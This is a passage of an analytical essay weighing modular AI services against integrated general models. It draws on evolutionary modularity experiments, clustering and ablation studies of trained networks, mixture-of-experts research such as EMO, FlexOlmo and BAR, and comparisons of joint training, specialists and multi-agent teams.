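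A changing environment may cause modularity to evolve. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved four-input circuits made of simple logic gates. One goal was to report whether the first two inputs differed and the last two also differed. Another was to report whether either pair differed. Circuits that evolved towards a single fixed goal solved it but had no clear parts. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations, the circuits evolved a separate module for each pair and adapted to each switch within a few generations. Both goals required the same two comparisons, so only the part that combined the results had to change.

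An invented example shows how changing goals can remove a connection. Suppose a system's output is a × x + b × y, and evolution sets a and b. At first, the environment always supplies x = 1 and y = 1 and rewards an output of 1. Any pair that adds up to 1 works, such as a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Then the environment switches to x = 1 and y = −1, and still rewards an output of 1. Now a − b must also equal 1, and the only pair that works in both environments is a = 1 and b = 0, which cuts the connection to y. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, solved a simple model of such changes exactly and used it to explain why they can make evolution much faster.

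Tangled designs can work well. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes a circuit that evolved towards one fixed goal. It solved the task perfectly with 11 gates, the fewest possible, and had no clear modules. This supports part of the case for integration, because it shows that a search aimed at one unchanging task can find a compact design that is not divided the way a person would divide it. The disadvantage of such a design appears only when the task changes.

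Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a different explanation, in which modules are a by-product of pressure to limit connections. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. They evolved small neural networks to detect whether the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image both contained a pattern of interest. The task never changed. In 50 runs, selection depended on accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time. Each run lasted 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000.

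To measure modularity, they divided each network into its most natural clusters and calculated Q, roughly the share of connections inside clusters minus the share expected by chance. If 90% of connections fall inside two equal clusters, where 50% would be expected by chance, Q is 0.4.

| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that separated left from right | None | 56% |
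| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when either half could contain a pattern | 65 | 3 |

The connection cost improved accuracy as well as modularity, even though it added a constraint. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters for evolution to adjust, and that a mutation in one module is less likely to disrupt another. A separate search found many perfect networks with high connection costs and no modules, so selecting for accuracy alone did not favour modular ones. Connection costs also increased modularity when the task could not be divided, though by less. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that the same cost leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which makes them adapt even faster.

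The form that mutations take can also affect whether modules evolve. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations in which the goal had separable parts. Mutations that multiplied the strength of a connection by a random number produced modules, while mutations that added a random number generally did not. Multiplication tends to keep weak connections weak. A connection with a strength of 0.01 stays weak if a mutation halves or doubles it, but becomes strong if a mutation adds 0.5. Changing goals don't always produce modules either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target kept alternating and modularity did not increase under any of the settings tested.

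These networks were tiny and had nothing like a mind, but they show that knowing a search used a lot of computation is not enough to predict what it will build. With the same task and algorithm, a small penalty on connections raised the share of networks with separate left and right modules from none to more than half. An argument from evolution to AI therefore has to compare the conditions of the search as well as its scale.

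Some of those conditions differ in ordinary training. A computer multiplying a full table of weights usually takes as long to process a zero as any other number, so removing a connection saves nothing unless engineers arrange for it to. Training also changes each weight by adding a small step, which resembles the mutation rule that tended not to produce modules, although training steps follow a gradient rather than being random. Learning to predict text, however, involves many problems that share sub-problems, much as Kashtan and Alon's changing goals did. Because some of these conditions favour modularity and others don't, only measurements can settle how modular a trained network is.

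### From evolution to AI development

Evolution and training also differ in a more basic way. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that the human genome is far too small to specify the brain's wiring. It has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Evolution could therefore encode only a general layout and rules for learning, and each person's experience shapes the detailed wiring. Training a neural network sets every weight directly. It corresponds partly to evolution and partly to a lifetime of learning, so the human example doesn't show what a process that merges the two should produce.

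Drexler made a broader objection in 2019, which was that people who forecast AI often assume without noticing that it will have the features of an organism. He contrasted the two as follows:

| | Organisms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Source of new individuals | Birth and growth | Copying files |
| Basis of learning | Individual experience | Pooled training data |
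| Skills each one needs | General life skills | Skills for a specific task |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Usefulness |
| Continuous existence, self-modification and action in the world | Necessary | Optional |

An animal has to find food, avoid predators and raise young using only its own brain. It can't download a skill or pass a problem to a better-qualified brain, so evolution had to give each individual a full set of abilities. Engineers don't face that requirement. Drexler illustrated the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose a certain hazard comes up once in 100,000 hours of driving. A person who drives 400 hours a year would meet it about once in 250 years, but a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven the same amount, would meet it 400 times a year. Developers can train on the fleet's combined experience and send the result to every car.

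This argument is strong against the expectation that AI will consist of self-contained, goal-seeking individuals, but weaker against integration. Because AI systems can be copied, developers don't have to put every skill in each one, but they can also develop general abilities once and reuse them everywhere, which Barnett saw as the main advantage of foundation models. For the same reason, the row about skills describes current AI least accurately.

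Drexler thought it plausible that a general ability to learn has to come from human-like experience of the world, because the only known case, the human mind, arose that way. But he distinguished learning a skill from having the goals of the creature that first learned it. Developers could train a system through open-ended exploration and then use what it had learned in a bounded service.

In 2020 Ngo moved some way towards this view, arguing that intelligence does not automatically bring agency. Planning far ahead, caring about large-scale outcomes and understanding one's own effect on the world are separate abilities, and Ngo thought they would appear only if training selected for them. Just as the human visual system does sophisticated work without pursuing goals, a model trained mainly to answer questions might become very capable without pursuing any. A model trained by acting in a complex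 world, especially against competitors, would probably become more agent-like. Ngo also expected economic pressure to favour more agent-like systems because they are more useful.

This is a better argument than the one in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, because it specifies which features of human history should matter. Developers increasingly reproduce some of these features when they train models on long tasks with tools, as OpenAI did for Deep Research. But both arguments are more directly relevant to agency than to integration.

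### How much one example can show

Someone who has no idea what share of general intelligences are agent-like might treat every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The probability that the next one will be agent-like is then 1/2. By Laplace's rule of succession, seeing one agent-like example raises it to 2/3, assuming the next case comes from the same process as the first. If there is only an even chance that it does, and the example is otherwise irrelevant, the probability rises to about 58%. Ngo's word "prior" suits an update this small, since better evidence about AI systems could easily outweigh it.

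Other animals add a little evidence. Apes and crows evolved flexible problem-solving separately, and in both groups the animals that have this ability also have goals. An octopus has more neurons in its arms than in its central brain, which suggests that a clever animal can distribute much of its control. But all these animals are products of evolution, so they can't show whether engineering would produce similar minds.

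People are also bound to find themselves in a species that became intelligent. Whether evolution produces general intelligence on one habitable planet in ten or one in a billion, anyone who asks how often this happens will know of at least one success. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined how this selection effect weakens arguments that AI is easy to build because evolution produced human intelligence. The effect weakens Ngo's argument less, because his argument concerns the form intelligence takes rather than how often it appears. Given that observers exist, their form is still some evidence about which forms evolution reaches most readily. That evidence would be misleading if other forms of intelligence, such as one spread across a colony, were less likely to include anyone who asks these questions.

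A third difficulty is that the human brain developed under tight physical limits. It makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and it has to fit inside a skull that can pass through the birth canal. It runs on about 20 watts, whereas large data centres use hundreds of millions. Removing these limits could affect AI in two opposite ways:

- Scarce tissue encourages a brain to use the same areas for many tasks. With more room and power, an AI developer could afford thousands of separate specialists.
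- Costly connections encourage a brain to divide itself into modules. With cheaper connections, an AI system could link parts that a brain has to keep apart.

Drexler's expectations fit the first effect, and Shah's suggestion that people work in structured ways because their brains are small fits the second. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The limits are therefore a reason to give the human example less weight, but they don't show in which direction AI will differ.

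### Human intelligence as a group achievement

The human example also changes depending on whether we consider a person or a society. No individual could design and build an aircraft from raw materials, as Ngo pointed out in a 2020 essay about AGIs that work as collectives. Humans became a problem for chimpanzees because millions of humans accumulated knowledge over many generations and together became far more capable than any of them alone, not because one human was clever enough to take over the world.

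That seems to favour services, but a human group is not much like CAIS. Ngo distinguished a collective AGI from services and from a single AGI whose modules train together. The members of a collective are each generally intelligent, start out much alike and can exchange roles. An accountant can read a map, comfort a friend and learn a new trade, and a firm relies on such abilities when its procedures don't cover a situation. Human society is therefore a precedent for dividing work among generalists, but offers much less support for building general ability out of narrow parts.

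Some of the reasons people divide their work may not apply to AI either. In 1776, Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten workers, each doing at most two or three of the steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that any of them could have made 20 a day alone. Smith attributed the gain partly to practice and partly to the time saved by not switching tasks. People also have limited time to train, so someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon can't spend as long learning each of 20 other professions. But a model can learn from the records of all those professions in one training run, and every copy of the model then has what it learned. Other reasons for dividing work would remain, such as working on several things at once or having someone else check the answer.

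People also cannot choose where one mind ends and the next begins. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. Within one brain, roughly 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves. No such connection could evolve between two people, however useful it might have been for their work. AI developers can choose how much information each connection can carry, so the boundary between one system and several is partly a design decision.

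Ngo thought that close connections would make a large difference. In Ngo's thought experiment, a human with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together, because evolution would have shaped all the parts of the larger brain to fit each other. The available evidence supports this only weakly. Among living people, the correlation between brain size and test scores is only about 0.2, and whales have larger brains than humans. A better comparison would need a species that had evolved with the larger brain.

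But Ngo expected a collective AGI to be more flexible. People can rewrite a company's rules in a week but can't rearrange the lobes of their brains, and a collective AGI could likewise change how its members cooperate. One reader replied that brains are hard to modify for biological reasons that don't apply to software, and saw no evidence that an AGI's internal structure would have to be as rigid. Training a collective as a group is also difficult because a shared result doesn't show which member deserves the credit. When one agent starts to practise a new skill, it may disrupt the others and lower the group's score, and so learn to stop practising.

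## Whether trained networks form their own modules

Ngo had no objection to an AI made of modules, as long as people did not have to design them. If a network trained end to end develops parts with separate jobs, its success is evidence only against designed modules, and premise 7, that end-to-end training produces inseparable parts, is too strong.

Researchers look for modules in a trained network by clustering its connections, removing pieces and recording which tasks fail, and tracing which internal features affect which outputs. These methods can disagree because a tightly connected group of neurons does not necessarily have a recognisable function.

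### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest of the network. They scored each division by its normalised cut, which takes the share of each group's total connection strength that leads outside the group and adds up these shares. If a network splits into two equal groups, and a fifth of each group's connection strength leads to the other, the normalised cut is 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.4. If connection strength were unrelated to the groups, about half of each group's strength would lead outside, and the cut would be about 1.

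A network can get a low cut just because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Large networks trained to recognise objects in photographs were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results. In an earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Of ten networks trained on small colour photographs, only one was more clusterable than all its copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. That version also describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

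As in the evolutionary simulations, the task affected how modular the networks were. Filan and colleagues showed some networks two handwritten digits side by side. When the networks had to give the last digit of the sum, which lets them process each half separately, they were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies than when both halves always showed the same digit.

Clusters in the wiring are only indirect evidence of functional modules. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) cautions that this graph-theoretic modularity differs in important ways from what engineers mean by the term.

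### Removing parts to see what fails

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched directly for functions within a trained network. They froze the network and learned a mask that kept or deleted each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights that a chosen task did not need. The weights the mask kept were those responsible for the task, and reversing the mask deleted them and left the rest.

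In one test, networks had to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. When the researchers deleted the weights used for the first pair, a simple network's accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on the second pair was still 94%. The network had divided the work by pair, and so had learned addition twice. Weight sharing generally depended more on whether two tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same calculation. Training a small network as a whole was evidently not enough to make it develop a faculty once and use it everywhere, which is something integrated systems can do according to one argument in their favour (premise 5).

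Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied a similar method to tasks that combine two rules. An image network saw four pictures, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it, and had to pick out the fourth. Language networks had to find the exception among four sentences, using grammatical rules such as subject-verb agreement. In many networks, the researchers could find a part that handled one rule, such as "inside", and remove it while leaving the network's ability to use the other rule largely intact. Most networks did not divide the task perfectly. Pretrained language models had a more consistent structure than those without pretraining.

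Even when designers provide separate modules, a network may not learn to use them well. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) generated data from known rules and labelled each example with its rule. They compared a single network, modular networks that had to learn which module should handle which rule, and a modular network with one module assigned to each rule. The network with assigned modules did best, especially when there were many rules. The modular networks that learned their own division did only slightly better than the single network, and sometimes left one module unused while another handled two rules.

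In this case people specified a better division than training produced, which counts against premise 2. But the researchers had written the rules themselves, and no one has a comparable list of rules for practising law or writing essays.

### Specialised neurons in large language models

Evelina Fedorenko, whose brain-scan studies distinguished language from other mental abilities, has since helped look for the same division in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning such as arithmetic and code, and reasoning about physical objects and people.

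They identified important neurons by attribution patching, which uses pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron's score is the change in its activity between the two questions multiplied by a slope, which measures how sharply the model's preference for the right answer would shift if the neuron's activity changed slightly. If a neuron's activity is 2 for one question and 0.5 for the other, and the slope is 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. A neuron with a slope of zero scores zero, however much its activity changes.

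These scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues also tested the effect of changing neurons' activity directly. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with their activity on the other question in each pair, and measured how far accuracy fell on the other tasks.

| Neurons important for | Fall on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Fall on tasks of other kinds (points) |
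|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

No one designed this division, and the need to save energy can't explain it, because a language model saves no energy by keeping neurons inactive. Han and colleagues suggest that using separate neurons keeps learning about one kind of problem from overwriting what the model has learned about another. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The finer division therefore seems to come with the ability to reason, though GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) examines the broader split between language and the abilities that draw on it, and Han and colleagues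 describe its result as some degree of separation.

The results fit Drexler's expectation that distant skills need few direct links, but the method probably makes the models look more divided than they are. A neuron that is equally active on both questions of a pair scores zero, however much the model depends on it, so the method misses neurons that every task uses. The specialised neurons for the four kinds of task are also mostly in the same layers, with no boundary around them. Two tasks of the same kind shared only 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, against 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. A model may therefore contain many small, overlapping specialisations instead of four modules.

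### How a mixture of experts routes its inputs

A mixture of experts has boundaries from the start, because its designers divide some layers into separate sub-networks. Training decides what each one does. In each of these layers, the model handles every token as follows:

1. The token arrives as a vector, which represents the token and its context.
2. A small set of weights called the router multiplies this vector to give each expert a score.
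3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
4. The layer selects the few experts with the highest probabilities.
5. Each selected expert processes the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the layer uses the top two, its output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.24 times the second's. Some models rescale these weights to add up to 1. The choice of experts can change from token to token and from layer to layer, so a single request can involve most of the experts in the model.

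Without a constraint, routers tend to send nearly all input to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty, which discourages unequal use. This penalty can also discourage experts from specialising by subject. If developers calculate it over a small batch of mostly medical text, it pushes the router to spread that text across all the experts.

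### What the experts specialise in

Researchers rarely find that an expert specialises in a subject such as medicine or law. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into narrow, interpretable features. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and assigned each feature to one of about 50 topics. An expert's features covered about 11 topics on average, compared with one for a subject specialist and about 17 for random features. Lasy and colleagues argue that unrelated topics can share an expert because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

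*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Others continue patent documents, complete chemical names or handle the administrative geography of Iran. The researchers had a language model write a one-sentence label for each expert. A second model then used the label to judge which passages had activated that expert. Most labels scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The researchers also wrote new sentences to fit some of the labels. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. In 80% of cases, the router did not choose that expert at all for sentences written to fit other experts.

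Descriptions from Lasy and colleagues scored lower than those from Herbst and colleagues, at 0.60 for OLMoE, a small model that both teams studied, and 0.49 for a larger model. The teams used different tests, and how they chose examples may also have affected the scores. Herbst and colleagues based each label on the 20 passages where the expert had its largest effect, so a label can correctly describe an expert's most prominent function but omit several others.

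Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) are more sceptical in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. A router does only one multiplication, so it sends tokens with similar vectors to similar experts. People can therefore understand its choices only as well as they understand the vectors. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their use of experts overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) adds that existing measures of specialisation are hard to interpret. People can thus name something that many experts do, but they can't yet give the full description of an expert's function that a service would have.

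Removing experts is a more practical test. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary mixture of 128 experts, then kept only the quarter used most for a given subject. Accuracy on that subject's exam questions fell by about 10 points, so the model had no self-contained section for a subject such as physics.

They then trained a second model, EMO, with an added rule that all the tokens in a document had to use experts from a shared pool. Different documents could use different pools. They also calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, so that it no longer pushed each document's tokens to spread across the experts. Using only a quarter of its experts, EMO lost only about 1 point, and with an eighth it lost about 3. Its groups of experts matched subjects such as health or US politics, whereas routing in the ordinary model had followed categories such as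 prepositions and definite articles.

The complete EMO scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on four of five sets of tests, for example 12.0 against 13.9 on school mathematics, although Wang and colleagues say that it matches the ordinary model. Still, a small change in training produced usable modules with little loss in performance. People contributed only the assumption that a document's words belong together, and did not specify the subjects. That is much less than designing a module but more than leaving everything to training.

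### Experts trained apart and then joined

Some developers go further and train the experts separately. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) aims to let organisations such as hospitals contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts with the same public model and copies the part that will become its expert. It trains the copy on its own data alongside the frozen original, so that all the experts learn to work with the same component. It also trains a vector that the router uses to select its expert. Developers then combine the experts in one network and stack their vectors to form the router, which they can then tune briefly on public text.

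Shi and colleagues compared this method with joint training, using public text plus collections of mathematics, code and educational writing:

| System | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo, with experts trained apart | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training with the same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

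Joint training was better when data was limited, and separate training was slightly better when computation was limited. Much of FlexOlmo's success came from training each expert alongside a frozen model. When experts trained without it, the combined system scored only 38.8. The separately trained modules could work together because people had fixed a common standard in advance.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to later stages of training, including reinforcement learning. Its system, BAR, adds experts in mathematics, programming, tool use and safety to an existing model. BAR scored 49.1 overall, compared with 50.5 for retraining a single model on everything and 47.8 for repeating only the later stages. The comparison somewhat favours BAR, because it runs five experts of 7 billion parameters each, while the retrained models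 have 7 billion in total. But BAR's developers can replace one expert at a time. Substituting a better programming expert raised the programming score by 16.5 points and changed every other score by less than 2.

The boundaries were harder to maintain than in FlexOlmo. When Morrison and colleagues froze all the layers that the experts share, the tool-use expert could not learn the new symbols it needed and scored 20.3 instead of 46.4. They therefore had to let each expert change some shared layers during training and then average the versions. The combined model also worked well only with at least four of its five experts running for each token. With two, its mathematics score fell from 56.2 to 23.4.

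### How close these modules come to services

CAIS needs parts with known jobs, limited interfaces and results that developers can check individually. Experts trained separately come closest to having known jobs because people chose each one's training data, but that choice does not fully determine what an expert does in the combined system. FlexOlmo's router usually sends mathematical text to the mathematics expert, but it also often uses the public expert, and the combination varies by layer.

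The interfaces are much further from what CAIS needs, because a mixture of experts limits which experts run but hardly limits the information that passes between them. FlexOlmo's experts read and write vectors of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 numbers for every token. These vectors also carry the information that the rest of the network uses. In the speech cascade, by comparison, a person can read everything that passes from the recogniser to the translator.

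Separate testing has worked better than the width of these interfaces would suggest. Morrison and colleagues tested each expert beside the original model and again after joining them all:

| Skill | Expert with the original model only | All experts joined |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Programming | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Tool use | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 94.6 | 94.0 |

In the early tests, chat scores fell as a side effect. The original model scored 48.9, while each expert's version and the joined model scored between 38 and 43.

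Such tests can still miss what the parts do together. On a set of nine multiple-choice tests, FlexOlmo's public model scored 68.7 and none of the seven specialised experts scored above 64.7, but the combined system scored 70.8. Combining experts could also produce harmful behaviour that none of them showed alone. Changes to one part can also have less effect in the full model. When Wang and colleagues retrained a group of EMO's experts and put it back, the full model improved, but not to the level of the group on its own.

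Premise 7 is too strong, because training often separates functions to some degree and small changes in method can separate them further. Ngo's narrower objection is better supported. The most service-like modules are those whose subjects people chose, but FlexOlmo and BAR both build them from a general model already trained as a whole. People decided where to divide the later learning, but they did not divide the language and general knowledge that all the experts rely on.

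## One general model, specialists or a team of agents

FlexOlmo and BAR add experts to a general model. Developers could instead keep training that model on every new task, offer specialists as separate products, or have several copies of a model divide the work under an orchestrator. Which option suits a wide range of tasks depends partly on how much the tasks have in common. Ngo expected tasks to draw heavily on the same faculties (premise 5), while Drexler expected few useful links between distant skills.

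### Where training on one task helps another

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models in five areas: mathematics, science, programming, following detailed instructions, and using software tools. They trained a specialist for each area, then compared the five specialists with three kinds of single model:

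- **Joint training** uses one run of reinforcement learning on a mixture of all the tasks.
- **Merging** adds up the changes that each specialist's training made to the original weights, multiplies the total by 0.6 and applies it to the original model.
- **Distillation** has a new model answer tasks from every area, while the specialist for that area provides feedback on each token.

| | Average score, 4 billion parameters | Average score, 8 billion parameters | Training cost in GPU-hours |
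|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.0 | 42.0 | None |
| Five specialists | 63.9 | 53.8 | 5,220 and 4,670 |
| Joint training | 62.3 | 54.6 | 3,042 and 3,138 |
| Merging | 63.7 | 53.7 | 5,220 and 4,670 |
| Distillation | 63.3 | 53.2 | 5,960 and 5,569 |

On average, one jointly trained model did about as well as five specialists, and joint training cost at least about a third less. Results on individual tests varied much more. The larger jointly trained model scored 45.7 and 47.2 on two mathematics contests, compared with 39.2 and 39.9 for the mathematics specialist. It was trained on only two thirds as many mathematics problems, so training in the other areas evidently helped. But on a test of following instructions, the smaller jointly trained model scored 39.8, compared with 49.0 for the specialist. Training the smaller model only to follow instructions also lowered its tool-use score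 by 9.8 points.

Wu and colleagues found the same grouping when they compared the changes in different specialists' weights. They used cosine similarity, the measure Drexler had suggested for matching tasks with services. In one middle layer, the similarity between mathematics and science was 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.05 in the larger one. For pairs involving instructions or tools, it was always within 0.0023 of zero. The shared faculties that Ngo expected therefore appear among mathematics, science and programming, but much less between those areas and instructions or tools. Even the highest similarities are low, so each specialist had changed the network mostly in its own direction.

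These similarities help explain what merging loses. Merging keeps 60% of each specialist's change, and the smaller merged model kept about 57% of the specialist's gain on the harder instruction-following test. Merging lost nothing in mathematics, because the changes from science and programming also improved performance there.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares similar methods in the same five areas and reports that joint training matched separate training followed by distillation while using 58.3% of the computation. The jointly trained model beat the specialist at following instructions, by 61.2 to 59.5, on the test where Wu and colleagues had found a large loss, but did slightly worse at programming. Which areas suffer from joint training thus seems to depend on the starting model and the training procedure as well as on the tasks.

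*One Step, One Lead* (2026) reports more interference. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of four areas, did not match the scores that separate training achieved in each. This is partly because an update that improves one area can undo some of the previous update's effect on another. Better algorithms could reduce such losses without training the areas separately.

Training on images can also improve performance on text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reports in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) that its Kimi K2.5 model's scores rose after reinforcement learning on tasks with images, from 84.7% to 86.4% on a text-only test of general knowledge and from 84.3% to 86.4% on difficult science questions. Extra training on text might have done the same, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. A better-controlled experiment held the total amounts of text and image data fixed.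 The model scored 45.5 on text knowledge when Moonshot mixed in images from the start, compared with 43.1 when it added them only in the last fifth of training.

All the specialists in these language-model experiments began as copies of one pretrained model, so they already shared most of what they knew. Later training may have added less than the scores suggest. When Wu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts at each contest problem, their smaller original model solved about as many as the three combined models. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about specialists trained from scratch, which would have to learn language and general knowledge separately.

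### Specialists as a stage of training

Several companies train specialists and then combine them into one general product. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, programming or work with tools. Each specialist learns first from selected examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards designed for its area. A single model then learns from all of them by distillation. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists as teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which also lists several other models made in a similar way. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a version with three specialists, for general tasks, work with tools and programming.

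This procedure avoids some of the interference between areas. It also gives the final model more informative feedback than a reward for each answer would, because a teacher can correct every token. However, Wu and colleagues found that a model trained only to imitate its teachers does not surpass them on average.

People choose the areas and train the specialists separately, as CAIS would lead us to expect, but customers use a single model distilled from them. This is partly for convenience, since a company offering five specialists would have to run five models and send each request to the right one. DeepSeek's method is therefore good evidence that separate training is useful, but only weak evidence for offering the specialists as separate services.

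### General models, tuned models and routers

Comparisons of finished products are harder to interpret, because a general model and a specialised one usually differ in size and age too. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% and GPT-4, given a few worked examples, scored 81.4%. GPT-4's score rose to 90.2% when the researchers added a procedure that found similar solved questions, prompted the model to reason step by step and combined several answers. A general model could therefore beat a specialised one without further medical training, but it needed a procedure that people had designed and more computation for each question.

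Even where a general model gives the best answers, it may be too expensive for routine work, as Barnett argued. A router can send some of that work to a cheaper model. In 2024 Isaac Ong and colleagues trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and Mixtral, a much cheaper general model. On one set of conversation tasks, their best router kept 95% of GPT-4's score while sending it 14% of the requests. On a broad exam of academic subjects, keeping 95% of the score required sending GPT-4 more than half of the questions.

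Suppose a large model costs 20 cents per request and a small one costs 1 cent. If the router sends 14% of requests to the large model, the average cost is 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 1, or about 3.7 cents, a saving of more than 80%. If it has to send 54%, the average is about 11.3 cents and the saving is less than half. The saving therefore depends on how many requests are easy and how well the router identifies them before any model has tried to answer.

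A router does the simplest part of the matching that Drexler described, but Ong's routers divided requests between two models mainly by difficulty, and either model could attempt any request.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

A team of agents usually does more computation than a single agent, so a higher score may not come from the teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate these causes. Working at Google and MIT, they gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and budget for reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per attempt. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and compared a single agent with four types of team:

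- In an **independent** team, agents work alone and a final step combines their answers without checking them.
- In a **centralised** team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a **decentralised** team, agents debate with each other until they agree.
- A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message each other directly.

The table gives average success rates:

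| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
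| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |

Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation while a second studied company filings and a third looked at operations. None needed to know much about the others' progress. Making a stone wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to find the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to make the wall. Some of these tasks therefore fit Ngo's claim that many valuable tasks don't divide well (premise 4), while others don't.

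Coordination also leaves fewer tokens for reasoning in each turn. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, so a budget of 4,800 tokens allowed about 670 per turn. A hybrid team took 44.3 turns, which left about 110 tokens for each. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 turns for a team of ten.

From records of the agents' work, Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. On average, single agents failed at 53.4% of tasks, independent teams at 63.0% and centralised teams at 53.7%. Independent teams were thus about 1.2 times as likely to fail as single agents. Checking by an orchestrator removed nearly all of this disadvantage but did not make centralised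 teams better than single agents overall.

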